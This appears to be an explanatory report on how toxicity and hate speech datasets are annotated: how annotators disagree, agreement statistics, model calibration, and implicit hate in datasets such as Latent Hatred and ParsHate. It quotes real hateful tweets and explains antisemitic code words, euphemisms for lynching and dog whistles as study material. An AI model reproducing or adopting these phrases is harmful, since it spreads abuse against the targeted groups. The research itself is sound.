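# Annotator Disagreement and Implicit Hate in Toxicity Datasets as a Test of Model Uncertainty

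## Toxicity labels, annotator agreement and model confidence

Toxicity datasets are collections of online posts labeled with terms such as "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful". Researchers and companies use them to train and test software that detects abuse. Several human annotators label each post independently, and they often disagree. Most datasets keep only one label per post, but some researchers now keep every annotator's label and check whether a model is uncertain about the same posts that annotators disagree on.

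### Toxic, offensive and hateful language

"Toxic" is usually the broadest of these words. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity and became the field's standard measuring tool. Jigsaw's definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on training language models to handle harmful text, instead uses "toxic" for vulgar or profane text, which need not be abusive. A cheerful message full of swearing would be toxic in that sense but probably not in Jigsaw's.

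The meaning of "offensive" varies in much the same way. OLID, a 2019 dataset of tweets, counts any profanity, insult or threat as offensive, along with targeted offence, whether veiled or direct. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces this wording. *SMARTER* (2025), a toxicity detection paper that collects definitions from several datasets, includes one that requires rude or obscene language to be intended to upset or embarrass people. A post swearing at a broken laptop is offensive under OLID's definition but not under this one, because it isn't meant to upset or embarrass anyone.

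Whether language is hateful depends on its target. The working definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* is communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. An insult to someone's cooking is offensive, but an insult to them as a member of an ethnic group may be hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built one of the early datasets around this difference in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They pointed out that people use words that are highly offensive to some groups when quoting rap lyrics or trading slurs over a video game, and they did not want to count all such language as hate. Stereotypes, metaphors, irony and jokes can also express hate without rude words, as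 *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification of Textual Hate Speech in English* (2025) notes. This indirect form is called implicit hate.

Neither law nor research has settled on one definition of hate speech. According to the United Nations, international human rights law has no universal definition, and the UN's own definition is broader than the incitement that this law prohibits. The United Kingdom, Canada and France prohibit hate speech, while the First Amendment protects it in the United States. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. It found no definition for 23 of them, a definition borrowed from earlier work for 71, and a new definition for 41.

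A workable convention is to use "toxic" as the umbrella term, "offensive" for language that is rude, insulting or obscene whoever the target is, and "hateful" for attacks on people over a protected characteristic. But no convention can make "hateful" mean the same thing in different datasets. Where the definition is loose, two annotators can disagree about a post without either misreading it.

### From five votes to one label

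Suppose five annotators read a post and choose between "offensive" and "not offensive". Three choose "offensive" and two choose "not offensive".

Under majority rule, the post enters the dataset as "offensive", with no record that the vote was close. This is the most common way to settle a split. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority and 27 that bring in extra annotators from outside the original pool. In eight datasets, the annotators or researchers discuss disagreements in meetings. Nine discard posts on which annotators disagree, so the example post would not appear in them. Five votes is also more than usual. Among datasets that send each post to only some of their annotators, most assign two people per post, and only a few go up to five.

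Most obviously, a majority label discards the margin of the vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, that with three annotators, a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, and a model that agrees with the outvoted annotator counts as wrong. If one of the two annotators who labeled the example post offensive changed her mind, the label would become "not offensive", and the correct answer would be reversed for every model trained or tested on that post.

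A majority vote also discards the reasons behind the votes, so it overrules mistakes and considered judgments in the same way. One of the two dissenters may have clicked the wrong button, or both may have read the post carefully and seen a harmless joke. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, such as those that come from ambiguous text or real disagreement, and distinguished them from errors such as slips of attention.

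HateXplain is a widely used dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual votes and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the test posts with disagreement, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that something was wrong with the post but disagreed about how to classify it.

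A soft label keeps the proportions, so the example post is labelled (0.6, 0.4), meaning 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive. One can read these figures as a record of how five people voted, or as an estimate of how likely another person would be to call the post offensive. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) takes the second reading in its statistical treatment, so the reliability of the estimate depends on the number of votes. According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023), Jigsaw trained Perspective on soft labels, so a text that three of ten annotators found toxic had a training target of 0.3. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where a text is truly uncertain, the distribution of votes is itself the correct answer, and there is no single true label to recover.

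A soft label still doesn't show how each annotator voted. Some researchers therefore take a perspectivist approach, building models with a separate output for each annotator.

It is often handy to have one number for how divided a vote was, and the usual choice is entropy. If p is the share of votes for each label, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

with the sum running over the labels. For the example post this is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. With two labels the maximum is 1 bit, for an exactly even split, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

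| Votes (offensive–not offensive) | Majority label | Soft label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | offensive | (1.0, 0.0) | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | offensive | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | offensive | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 bits |
| 2–3 | not offensive | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.97 bits |

A single dissenting vote raises the entropy from 0 to 0.72, which is most of the possible increase, so one careless annotator can make a clear post look contested. Entropy is also the same for a 3–2 vote and a 2–3 vote, although their majority labels are opposite.

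### Agreement across a whole dataset

Entropy describes a single post, but dataset creators usually also want to know how far their annotators agreed overall. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. With two annotators, it is the share of posts to which both gave the same label. With more than two, some may agree on a post while others do not, so the standard method is to calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. In the 3–2 vote, the three who chose "offensive" form three agreeing pairs and the other two form one, so the agreement on that post is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. A 4–1 vote gives 0.6. The average over all posts is the observed agreement.

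Annotators can often agree by chance, especially when one label is rare. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 90.5% of the items. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than chance, even though it sounds excellent.

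Chance-corrected measures subtract this accidental part. The usual one for more than two annotators is Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025) set out in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the votes. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached by the most they could have reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

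An invented dataset shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement makes. Five annotators label 100 posts as "hateful" or "not hateful". All five label 46 posts "not hateful" and 4 posts "hateful". One annotator votes "hateful" on another 20 posts, and two do on the remaining 30. "Hateful" therefore gets 100 of the 500 votes, and 80% of the labels are "not hateful". The observed agreement is (50 × 1 + 20 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.74, and chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. If the two labels had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

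The 74% agreement therefore comes largely from posts that no annotator thought hateful. On the posts that at least one annotator thought hateful, the annotators mostly disagreed. Majority voting would hide this disagreement by producing a dataset with 4 hateful posts in 100, although a fifth of all the votes were for "hateful".

Davidson and colleagues collected roughly 25,000 tweets and had three or more people label each one. The crowdsourcing platform reported an agreement score of 92%. Annotators labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech by majority vote but only 1.3% unanimously, about one in four of the majority's cases. For offensive language, the figures were 76% by majority and 53% unanimously, about seven in ten. The annotators agreed well on what was offensive but poorly on what was hateful, and the overall score does not show this difference.

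Annotators may label nearly every post "not hateful" because nearly every post is harmless, yet kappa discounts their agreement as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reviews this objection and the related criticism that kappa tends to understate agreement on rare categories. A low kappa on hate speech is therefore a reason to examine the individual votes, not proof that the annotators were guessing. Kappa is also a single number for a whole dataset, so it cannot show which posts annotators disagreed on.

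All these measures assume that disagreement is a defect. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. That is reasonable for tagging parts of speech, but Plank holds that it often fails for a question like "Is this comment toxic?" because more than one answer can be reasonable. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct either, since, as Artstein and Poesio warn, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

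### Confidence and calibration

A classifier here is a program that takes the text of a post and returns a probability for each possible label, such as 0.9 for "offensive" and 0.1 for "not offensive". The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, do not always supply these probabilities. When they don't, researchers have to estimate them, for instance by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers.

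Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. A well-calibrated model is correct on 90% of the posts where its confidence is 0.9. A model that is correct on only 70% of them is overconfident. A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If its confidence is 0.6 on every post and it is correct on 60% of them, it is perfectly calibrated but of little use.

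A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a calibrated probability, even when the model was trained on soft labels. Jigsaw trained Perspective on the share of annotators who found a text toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that its scores do not correspond to annotator agreement or to the severity or prevalence of toxic language. On their account, a score of 0.3 does not mean that about three people in ten would object. This is partly because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix unlike that of any real forum.

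Whether a model counts as underconfident also depends on what "correct" means. The usual standard is the majority label, which makes "offensive" the correct answer for the example post. Suppose a model predicts the majority label with a confidence of 0.6 on a thousand posts, each of which split its annotators 3–2. It matches the majority every time, so by the usual calculation it is badly underconfident, even though its probabilities match the split in human votes exactly. Baan and colleagues concluded from cases like this that the majority label is the wrong standard wherever people inherently disagree.

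### Divided annotators and uncertain models

They propose instead that a faithful classifier should predict the uncertainty people show about a given text, which is the idea at issue here. More loosely, a model that interprets posts correctly should be less confident about a contested post than about a clear one.

The idea has a strict and a relaxed version. In the strict version, the model's probabilities should match the soft label, so the example post should get about 0.6 and 0.4. In the relaxed version, the model only has to be less confident on posts that annotators disagree about than on posts they agree about. A model with a confidence of 0.95 on unanimous posts and 0.8 on posts with a 3–2 split meets the relaxed requirement but not the strict one.

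Annotators often disagree about a post because it contains evidence for two readings, such as a slur in a friendly exchange or a stereotype in a joke. A model that uses both kinds of evidence should have intermediate confidence. If its confidence on such a post is 0.99, it has probably relied on one feature, perhaps the slur, and missed the rest.

A model's confidence is limited evidence of whether it has captured disagreement among annotators. An unfamiliar dialect or a garbled sentence can also lower confidence to 0.6, for reasons unrelated to how people would vote. High confidence on a split post can also be legitimate. If a platform's written rules ban a particular word outright, a post containing it breaks the rules even if two in five people don't object. And if the two dissenting votes were mistakes, there was no real disagreement for the model to reflect.

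A content moderation platform might remove posts automatically when a model's confidence that they are hateful is above 0.9, leave them up when it is below 0.5, and send the rest to a human moderator. This policy depends on contested posts falling in the middle band. If the model's confidence is as high on them as on other posts, the software decides them without human review, and nobody learns that they were disputed. Muhumuza and colleagues found signs of this problem in a classifier that they trained on HateXplain's majority labels. On posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 0.71. They recommend flagging contested posts for human review. Bazaid and Zubiaga likewise found that models made more errors on comments that had divided annotators, so automatic decisions are least reliable on the posts that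 most need review.

Developers also use these scores to filter language models' training data and to grade the models' output. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 in which researchers used it to filter training data and 61 in which they used it to help evaluate language models. Typically the researchers picked a cut-off and turned the score into a yes or no. Such a filter removes a text that two in five readers would defend just as readily as it removes one that nobody would defend. It can also remove text that hardly anyone would object to. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge, tended to get through.

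Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. The company attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and reduced demand for a standalone tool, which suggests that general-purpose language models will take over much of the work.

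## Explicit, implicit and contested hate

Implicit hate is hate speech in which readers have to infer the attack. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages people over protected characteristics or conveys harmful views about them. Explicit hate states the attack outright, in a slur or a declaration of hostility.

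This definition doesn't depend on how annotators vote. Researchers therefore can't test whether a model is uncertain where people disagree just by using a collection of implicit posts, because the annotators may have agreed about most of them.

### A typology of abusive language

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is the usual starting point for the distinction. The paper notes that researchers working on cyberbullying, offensive language and hate speech gave annotators contradictory guidelines, so the same kind of message was labelled hate speech in one dataset and merely offensive in another. It proposes instead to classify abuse by whether it is directed at a particular person or entity or at a generalised group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit.

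| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Go kill yourself" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| Generalised | A call to kill all the gay people in a city | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Explicit language, in their account, is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive". A racial slur has that potential even when a speaker uses it among friends. Implicit abuse does not immediately denote abuse. Waseem and colleagues compare the two to the linguistic distinction between denotation, which is a term's literal meaning, and connotation, which is what people in a culture associate with it. Taken literally, the comment about lawns describes where some people go and what they are good at. A reader has to know who "them" refers to in order to see the insult, which is that an ethnic group is fit only for menial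 work.

The typology covers abuse in general, and not all of its examples are hate speech. "Go kill yourself" is explicit abuse, but it is hate speech only if it attacks the person over a protected characteristic.

It also suggests two reasons for annotators to disagree. Waseem and colleagues expected directed abuse to be easier to label, because annotators can identify a victim and judge whether the words are abusive towards that person. They pointed to 93% agreement in work on cyberbullying, against kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. This comparison is weak because percentage agreement, unlike kappa, includes agreement by chance. They also said implicit abuse is considerably harder to annotate than explicit abuse, but they cited earlier work rather than measuring this themselves.

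The split between explicit and implicit hate is fairly coarse. *Decoding implicit hate speech*, a study of antisemitic comments on social media, distinguishes several levels of implicitness. The boundary is also hard to place. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, gives "all mullahs are nothing but filth" as an example of explicit hate. It counts a tweet about "beasts like Trump" as implicit because the insult is figurative, although both insults are obvious.

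Bokaei and colleagues also distinguish implicit hostility from unnamed targets. Only 7% of the hateful tweets in ParsHate express the hostility implicitly, but 35% leave the target unnamed. One tweet mourns Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022, and calls the people responsible "bastards" without saying who they are. The hostility is explicit, but readers have to infer that it is aimed at the regime.

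### Mild, ambiguous and polite language

Indirectly worded hate can be much more menacing than a slur used in passing, though the slur is more explicit. Waseem and colleagues class "Gas the skypes" as implicit because "skypes" is a code word for Jews on some forums, but the phrase calls for mass murder. ParsHate includes the tweet "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?", which a reader who knows the euphemism takes as a call for hanging.

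Implicit hate can be unambiguous. A phrase is ambiguous if even a well-informed reader could plausibly read it in two ways. The comment about mowing lawns has only one plausible meaning once the reader knows which group it is about. Some implicit hate does rely on ambiguity. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) describes dog whistles, which are deliberately ambiguous phrases that only part of an audience will recognise as hateful. Its example is the call by some right-wing American politicians to "protect the suburbs", which can pass as concern for community safety while appealing to anxieties about race. The innocent reading lets the speaker deny the appeal to race. Explicit words can also be ambiguous, as when a reader can't tell whether a slur is an insult or a joke between friends.

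Swear words don't determine whether hate is explicit or implicit, though it is easy to treat implicit hate as hate without them, partly because they are easy to search for. ElSherief and colleagues showed their annotators a tweet containing the words "brown people" and "hate them all" as an example of explicit hate. It needs no slur because it declares the hatred openly. They also showed a tweet that swears at its readers while calling black people brothers, as an example of a post that is not hateful. One of Waseem and colleagues' implicit examples is crude, but its antisemitism lies in the triple parentheses around a username, which antisemites use to mark someone as Jewish.

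### Implicit posts and contested posts

A post is contested when its annotators gave it different labels. Implicitness is therefore a matter of wording, while contestedness is a matter of how a particular group of people voted. Another group might vote unanimously on the same words. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Annotators mostly agree | Annotators are divided |
|---|---|---|
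| Explicit language | "Everyone from that country is scum and should be shot" | A gay man greets his friends with a homophobic slur |
| Implicit language | "The rats are moving in", above a photo of an immigrant family | "You can always go to those Muslim bastions of freedom" |

The last example is a real tweet. The other three are invented, so their columns are guesses about how most groups of annotators would vote. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2025), in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, took the real tweet from a dataset of tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by six people. They contrast it with "As a Muslim, I welcome #Brexit", where "Muslim" identifies the speaker and the annotators agreed. In the contested tweet, the word may be part of a sarcastic claim that Muslim countries are not free. Annotators who missed the sarcasm, or who thought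 it fair comment on governments, had no reason to call the tweet hateful.

The tweet's final label in that dataset is "not hateful". The tweet is implicit, and some annotators presumably thought it hateful. It would still be missing from any list of the dataset's hateful posts, because a contested post is included only if the annotators who thought it hateful won the vote.

Reclaimed slurs, which people use for themselves or their own group, are the clearest evidence for the explicit but contested cell. Botelho and colleagues had two trained annotators label each of 5,000 tweets containing images as hateful, reclaimed, counterspeech (a reply that challenges hate) or none of these. The two agreed on 69% of the tweets in the "none" category, 29% of the hateful ones and 14% of the reclaimed ones before an expert settled their differences. The slur is visible in a reclaimed post, but the annotators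 usually had little indication of who the author was.

### How Latent Hatred was made

Latent Hatred is the best-known English collection of implicit hate, and it shows how much a dataset depends on how its creators select and label posts.

ElSherief and colleagues began with a list of American hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that monitors extremism. They picked the three most-followed accounts in each of the eight largest ideological clusters, which include white nationalist, neo-Nazi, anti-Muslim, anti-immigrant and black separatist groups. This gave them about 4.7 million tweets, retweets and replies from 2015 to 2017, before Twitter banned many of the accounts.

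They then removed as much explicit material as they could. For each ideology, they found the 25 most characteristic words and kept only tweets that contained at least one of them. They discarded every remaining tweet that a classifier by Davidson and colleagues labelled offensive. Finally, they deleted any tweet containing a term from a list of swear words or a list of hate terms.

Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. They had first read definitions and examples and scored at least 90% on a short test. At least two workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets and all three agreed on 45.6%, so about half of the tweets were labelled by a two-to-one vote. Some of those splits were about whether a tweet was hateful at all, and others only about whether its hate was explicit or implicit,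 but the overall figures don't separate the two.

ElSherief and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.616, which they describe as moderate. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between tweets rather than between raters. They used the version for averaged ratings, which are steadier than a single worker's.

The majority labels were 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 not hateful. (These add up to 19,133, but the paper gives a total of 19,112.) About seven in ten tweets were not hateful, even though they came from hate groups' accounts and contained words those groups favour. About 16% of the hateful tweets were explicit, although the filters had removed every tweet with a listed swear word or hate term, so a keyword filter evidently can't separate explicit from implicit hate.

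### The six categories and the expert review

In the second stage, annotators sorted the implicit tweets into six categories. Crowdworkers reached less than 30% agreement, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants over seven small batches, discussing the disagreements after each one. The three assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 on the next 150 tweets and 0.55 on another 150 about halfway through the work.

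| Category | What it covers | Example | Tweets | Kappa at first and second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,455 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunting the in-group's power, or glorifying hate groups and their ideologies | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 1,176 | 0.63, 0.53 |
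| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime, terrorism or other bad traits; denying historical atrocities | A tweet asking someone to tell black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 1,032 | 0.67, 0.55 |
| Inferiority | Implying that one group is worth less than another, including comparisons to animals or disease | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 241 | 0.47, 0.41 |
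| Irony | Using sarcasm, humour or satire to demean a group | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 134 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| Threats and intimidation | Threatening a group's rights, freedoms or opportunities, or intimidating it in subtler ways | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 57 | 1.00, 0.66 |

A further 58 tweets went into an "other" category.

"Incitement" is much broader here than in law, since praise for Hitler qualifies even without a call to act. The categories also overlap, as ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge. Irony is a way of conveying a message, while the other five categories describe the message itself, so a sarcastic tweet about immigrants and crime could go under irony or stereotypes. That may be why agreement was lowest on irony. The perfect kappa for threats means little because threats were so rare that a random batch of 150 tweets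 would contain about two.

The experts, who had more training than the crowd, could also mark a tweet as not hateful. This removed 756 of the 4,909 tweets the crowd had labeled as implicit hate, or about 15%, and left 4,153.

The 15% shows that a sizeable part of the crowd's "implicit hate" was open to dispute, but it is not the crowd's error rate. After the training rounds, each expert worked alone on a separate share of the tweets, so in most of the disputed cases one research assistant overruled at least two crowdworkers. The experts agreed only moderately on which tweets were not hateful, with a kappa of about 0.55. They also reviewed only the tweets that the crowd had labelled implicit hate, so they could not find any hate among the 13,291 tweets that the crowd had labelled not hateful.

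*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to label text, still uses the crowd's labels as the ground truth for sorting tweets into explicit, implicit and no hate. It uses expert labels for the two follow-up tasks, choosing among the six categories and identifying the group under attack. A model that agreed with an expert about one of the 756 overturned tweets would be marked wrong on the sorting task.

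Latent Hatred began with tweets from hate groups, but three of its categories were so small that ElSherief and colleagues added tweets selected by a classifier and posts from two other datasets, and had their experts label them. The threat category grew from 57 tweets to 666, and the whole implicit collection from 4,153 to 6,346. The category sizes in the final version therefore don't show how common each kind of implicit hate is.

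### Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen

For each of the 6,346 tweets, two annotators also named the group under attack and wrote a short sentence stating what the tweet implied about it, such as "Mexicans are incompetent". ElSherief and colleagues adapted this method from Social Bias Frames, a 2020 dataset of 44,671 posts from several sources. Written implications capture differences in interpretation that votes miss. Two people may both vote that a post is hateful even though one reads it as a claim that immigrants are lazy and the other as a claim that they are criminals.

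Social Bias Frames does not label posts as explicit or implicit, though it contains many of both. ElSherief and colleagues found that 28.5% of its hateful posts include swear words, compared with 3.2% in Latent Hatred, and that 31% of the posts in Social Bias Frames are questions leading up to a mean joke. A model could learn to detect that format rather than the meaning of the jokes, and its score would then overstate how well it detects implicit hate.

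ToxiGen, from 2022, is a collection of machine-written statements balanced across identity groups. Generating statements makes it possible to collect a lot of subtle toxicity without searching social media. But a generated statement has no real author, thread or occasion, so annotators can't use these to decide what it means.

The non-hateful posts matter as much as the hateful ones. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) tested three language models on all three datasets, and they did well on ToxiGen but much worse on Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames. The paper attributes the difference to the non-hateful examples. In Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames, these often mention a minority group or a sensitive subject, as in the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". ToxiGen's are blander, such as one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century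 and another about the relief of confiding in someone.

A crude rule such as "hateful if it mentions a minority and something unpleasant" would score well on ToxiGen, so a high score there isn't good evidence that a model can recognize implicit hate. The same rule would wrongly flag the headline about vandals. A low score on Latent Hatred may mean that a model misses hidden hostility or that it flags ordinary news as hateful.

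### ParsHate and the share of hate that is implicit

ParsHate, a good example of current practice, avoids keyword searches because they favour explicit posts. It contains 1,000 tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022, half of them sampled at random. For the other half, a classifier estimated how likely each tweet was to be hateful, and 50 tweets were taken from each tenth of the scale so that the sample would include harmless, borderline and obviously hateful material. Three native Persian speakers labelled every tweet.

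They found 31% of the tweets hateful and 7% of those implicit. The implicit share of hateful tweets was 84% in Latent Hatred's first stage and about two-thirds in Botelho and colleagues' dataset. This share depends heavily on how a dataset's creators looked for hate. ElSherief and colleagues had filtered out explicit language, and Botelho and colleagues had drawn half of their tweets with search terms chosen partly to catch covert hate, so the higher shares do not show that English speakers are more indirect.

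ParsHate and Latent Hatred also define hate differently. Bokaei and colleagues count hostility towards political groups and occupations as hate, and 76% of the hate in ParsHate is political. Latent Hatred's instructions, which follow Twitter's policy, list characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability but not politics. Much of the hate in ParsHate would therefore be political abuse rather than hate in Latent Hatred.

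Bokaei and colleagues also found that just under half of the implicit tweets relied on a cultural or historical reference, 36% on sarcasm or figurative language and 16% on some other indirect method. One tweet says that a certain crowd had better not talk about religion any more, now that they hug Chávez's mother. It refers to Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, embracing Hugo Chávez's mother at Chávez's funeral, which became a religious controversy in Iran. A reader who didn't know this would see only a complaint. Annotators agreed least on the references, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.55 for sarcasm, mainly because some recognised an allusion that others missed. Models had even more trouble with implicit hate. Two models scored 84 out of 100 on explicit hate but below 10 on implicit hate, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

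The annotators also marked the words that justified each hateful label. Their kappa for these selections was 0.64 on explicit hate and 0.44 on implicit hate. Given the definition, we would expect lower agreement on implicit hate. If the hostility comes from how a sentence relates to an outside event, there may be no particular words to mark, and people who agree that a tweet is hateful can still disagree about which words make it hateful.

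### Do implicit posts divide annotators more?

The evidence on this is thin, and the two most direct comparisons point in opposite directions.

Bokaei and colleagues found that about 16% of implicit hate tweets needed discussion beyond a majority vote, compared with 6% of explicit ones. The difference is large but rests on few cases. About 220 of the roughly 3,100 hateful tweets (7%) were implicit, and about 35 of those needed discussion.

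Some of the gap may also arise because there are far more explicit tweets than implicit ones. The annotators typically had to discuss, among other things, whether a tweet's hate was explicit or implicit. Suppose they discussed 40 such tweets and labelled 20 explicit and 20 implicit. These tweets would make up 9% of the implicit tweets but less than 1% of the explicit ones. Implicit hate would then appear more disputed even if people found it no harder to recognise as hate.

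Botelho and colleagues were surprised to find the reverse, with their annotators agreeing more often on implicit than on explicit hate. They suggest two reasons. They had expected implicit hate to be difficult, so their written instructions explained it at greater length. Explicit posts also included slurs that might have been reclaimed, and annotators often couldn't tell without knowing who was speaking. Either explanation would mean that the level of disagreement depends on the instructions and the mix of posts as much as on implicitness itself.

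An older result fits the first explanation. In *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech Using a Weakly Supervised Two-path Bootstrapping Approach* (Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang, 2017), two annotators discussed very detailed guidelines and practised over several rounds. They then labelled 1,000 tweets for hate speech, defined to include implicit stereotyping, and reached a kappa of 0.855, far higher than the figures for Latent Hatred or ParsHate. They may have agreed partly because they had learned each other's habits during training, but the result shows that annotators can label a task that includes implicit hate very consistently.

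Comparing implicit hate with all other posts would not show whether it is more contested than explicit hate, because annotators disagree more about hateful posts in general. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the mean disagreement score was 0.50 for posts that the majority called hateful and 0.13 for the rest. Among the hateful posts, those that mentioned a social group tended to produce more agreement. This indirectly supports the idea that leaving the target unnamed makes a post harder to judge, although a post can name its target and still be implicit in other ways.

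Comparisons between whole datasets are even less reliable. Rizzi and colleagues list four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive language in which the share of items with full agreement ranges from 42% to 86%. The datasets differ in task, language and number of annotators, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than three. Latent Hatred and HateXplain are more similar, since both used three crowdworkers per item and three possible labels. Annotators were unanimous on about 46% of the tweets in Latent Hatred, which excludes most explicit language, and about 51% of the training posts in HateXplain, which was not filtered to remove slurs. Even this small gap may be due to differences between the two sets of labels.

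Any comparison based on final labels is also likely to underestimate disagreement on implicit hate. When only a minority of annotators find an implicit post hateful, the post is contested, but it is labelled "not hateful" and drops out of the count, like the tweet about bastions of freedom. Explicit posts can drop out in the same way, but probably less often, since a slur is hard to overlook.

Implicit posts probably divide annotators with little training somewhat more than explicit posts do, and good instructions can probably remove much of the difference. "Implicit" is therefore a weak stand-in for "contested". Individual votes are a much better guide than the implicit label to which posts a model should be unsure about.

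## How annotators are instructed and what they are asked

How annotators label a post depends partly on the task they are given. A team that asks for their opinions will usually record more disagreement than a team that gives them detailed rules, even if both show the same posts to similar people. The answer options, the order of the questions and the selection of posts also affect how much disagreement a dataset records.

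### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two main approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgement of a post, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one written standard, even if they disagree with it.

The main advantage of descriptive annotation is that, like a detailed opinion survey, it shows which posts people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries where people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language was, but agreed everywhere that support for mass murder was very harmful. Developers can also use annotators' votes to train models of different people's views, or to estimate how acceptable users would find a moderation decision. The drawback is that a representative picture of opinion takes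 dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and the one dataset they cite on that scale had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. There is also no correct answer to check the votes against, so developers can't tell a mistake from an unusual opinion.

Prescriptive annotation suits a social media company that wants software to apply its content policy consistently, whatever the public thinks of that policy. Written rules also make disagreement useful for quality control, because a split vote means someone misapplied the rules or the rules were inadequate. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But good rules are hard to write. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Someone also has to decide whose view the rules should express.

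Röttger and colleagues don't favor either the descriptive or the prescriptive approach, but they criticize datasets that follow neither. They reviewed eleven English-language datasets of abuse and rated four as descriptive to some degree, five as prescriptive and two as neither. One of those two, by Davidson and colleagues, uses a short definition of hate speech that depends partly on the author's intent, which annotators had to guess. Bhandari recommends that dataset creators publish their guidelines so that later users can judge whether the labels suit their purpose.

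### The same 200 tweets under three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 annotators in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. The groups received different instructions but labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
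|---|---|---|---|---|
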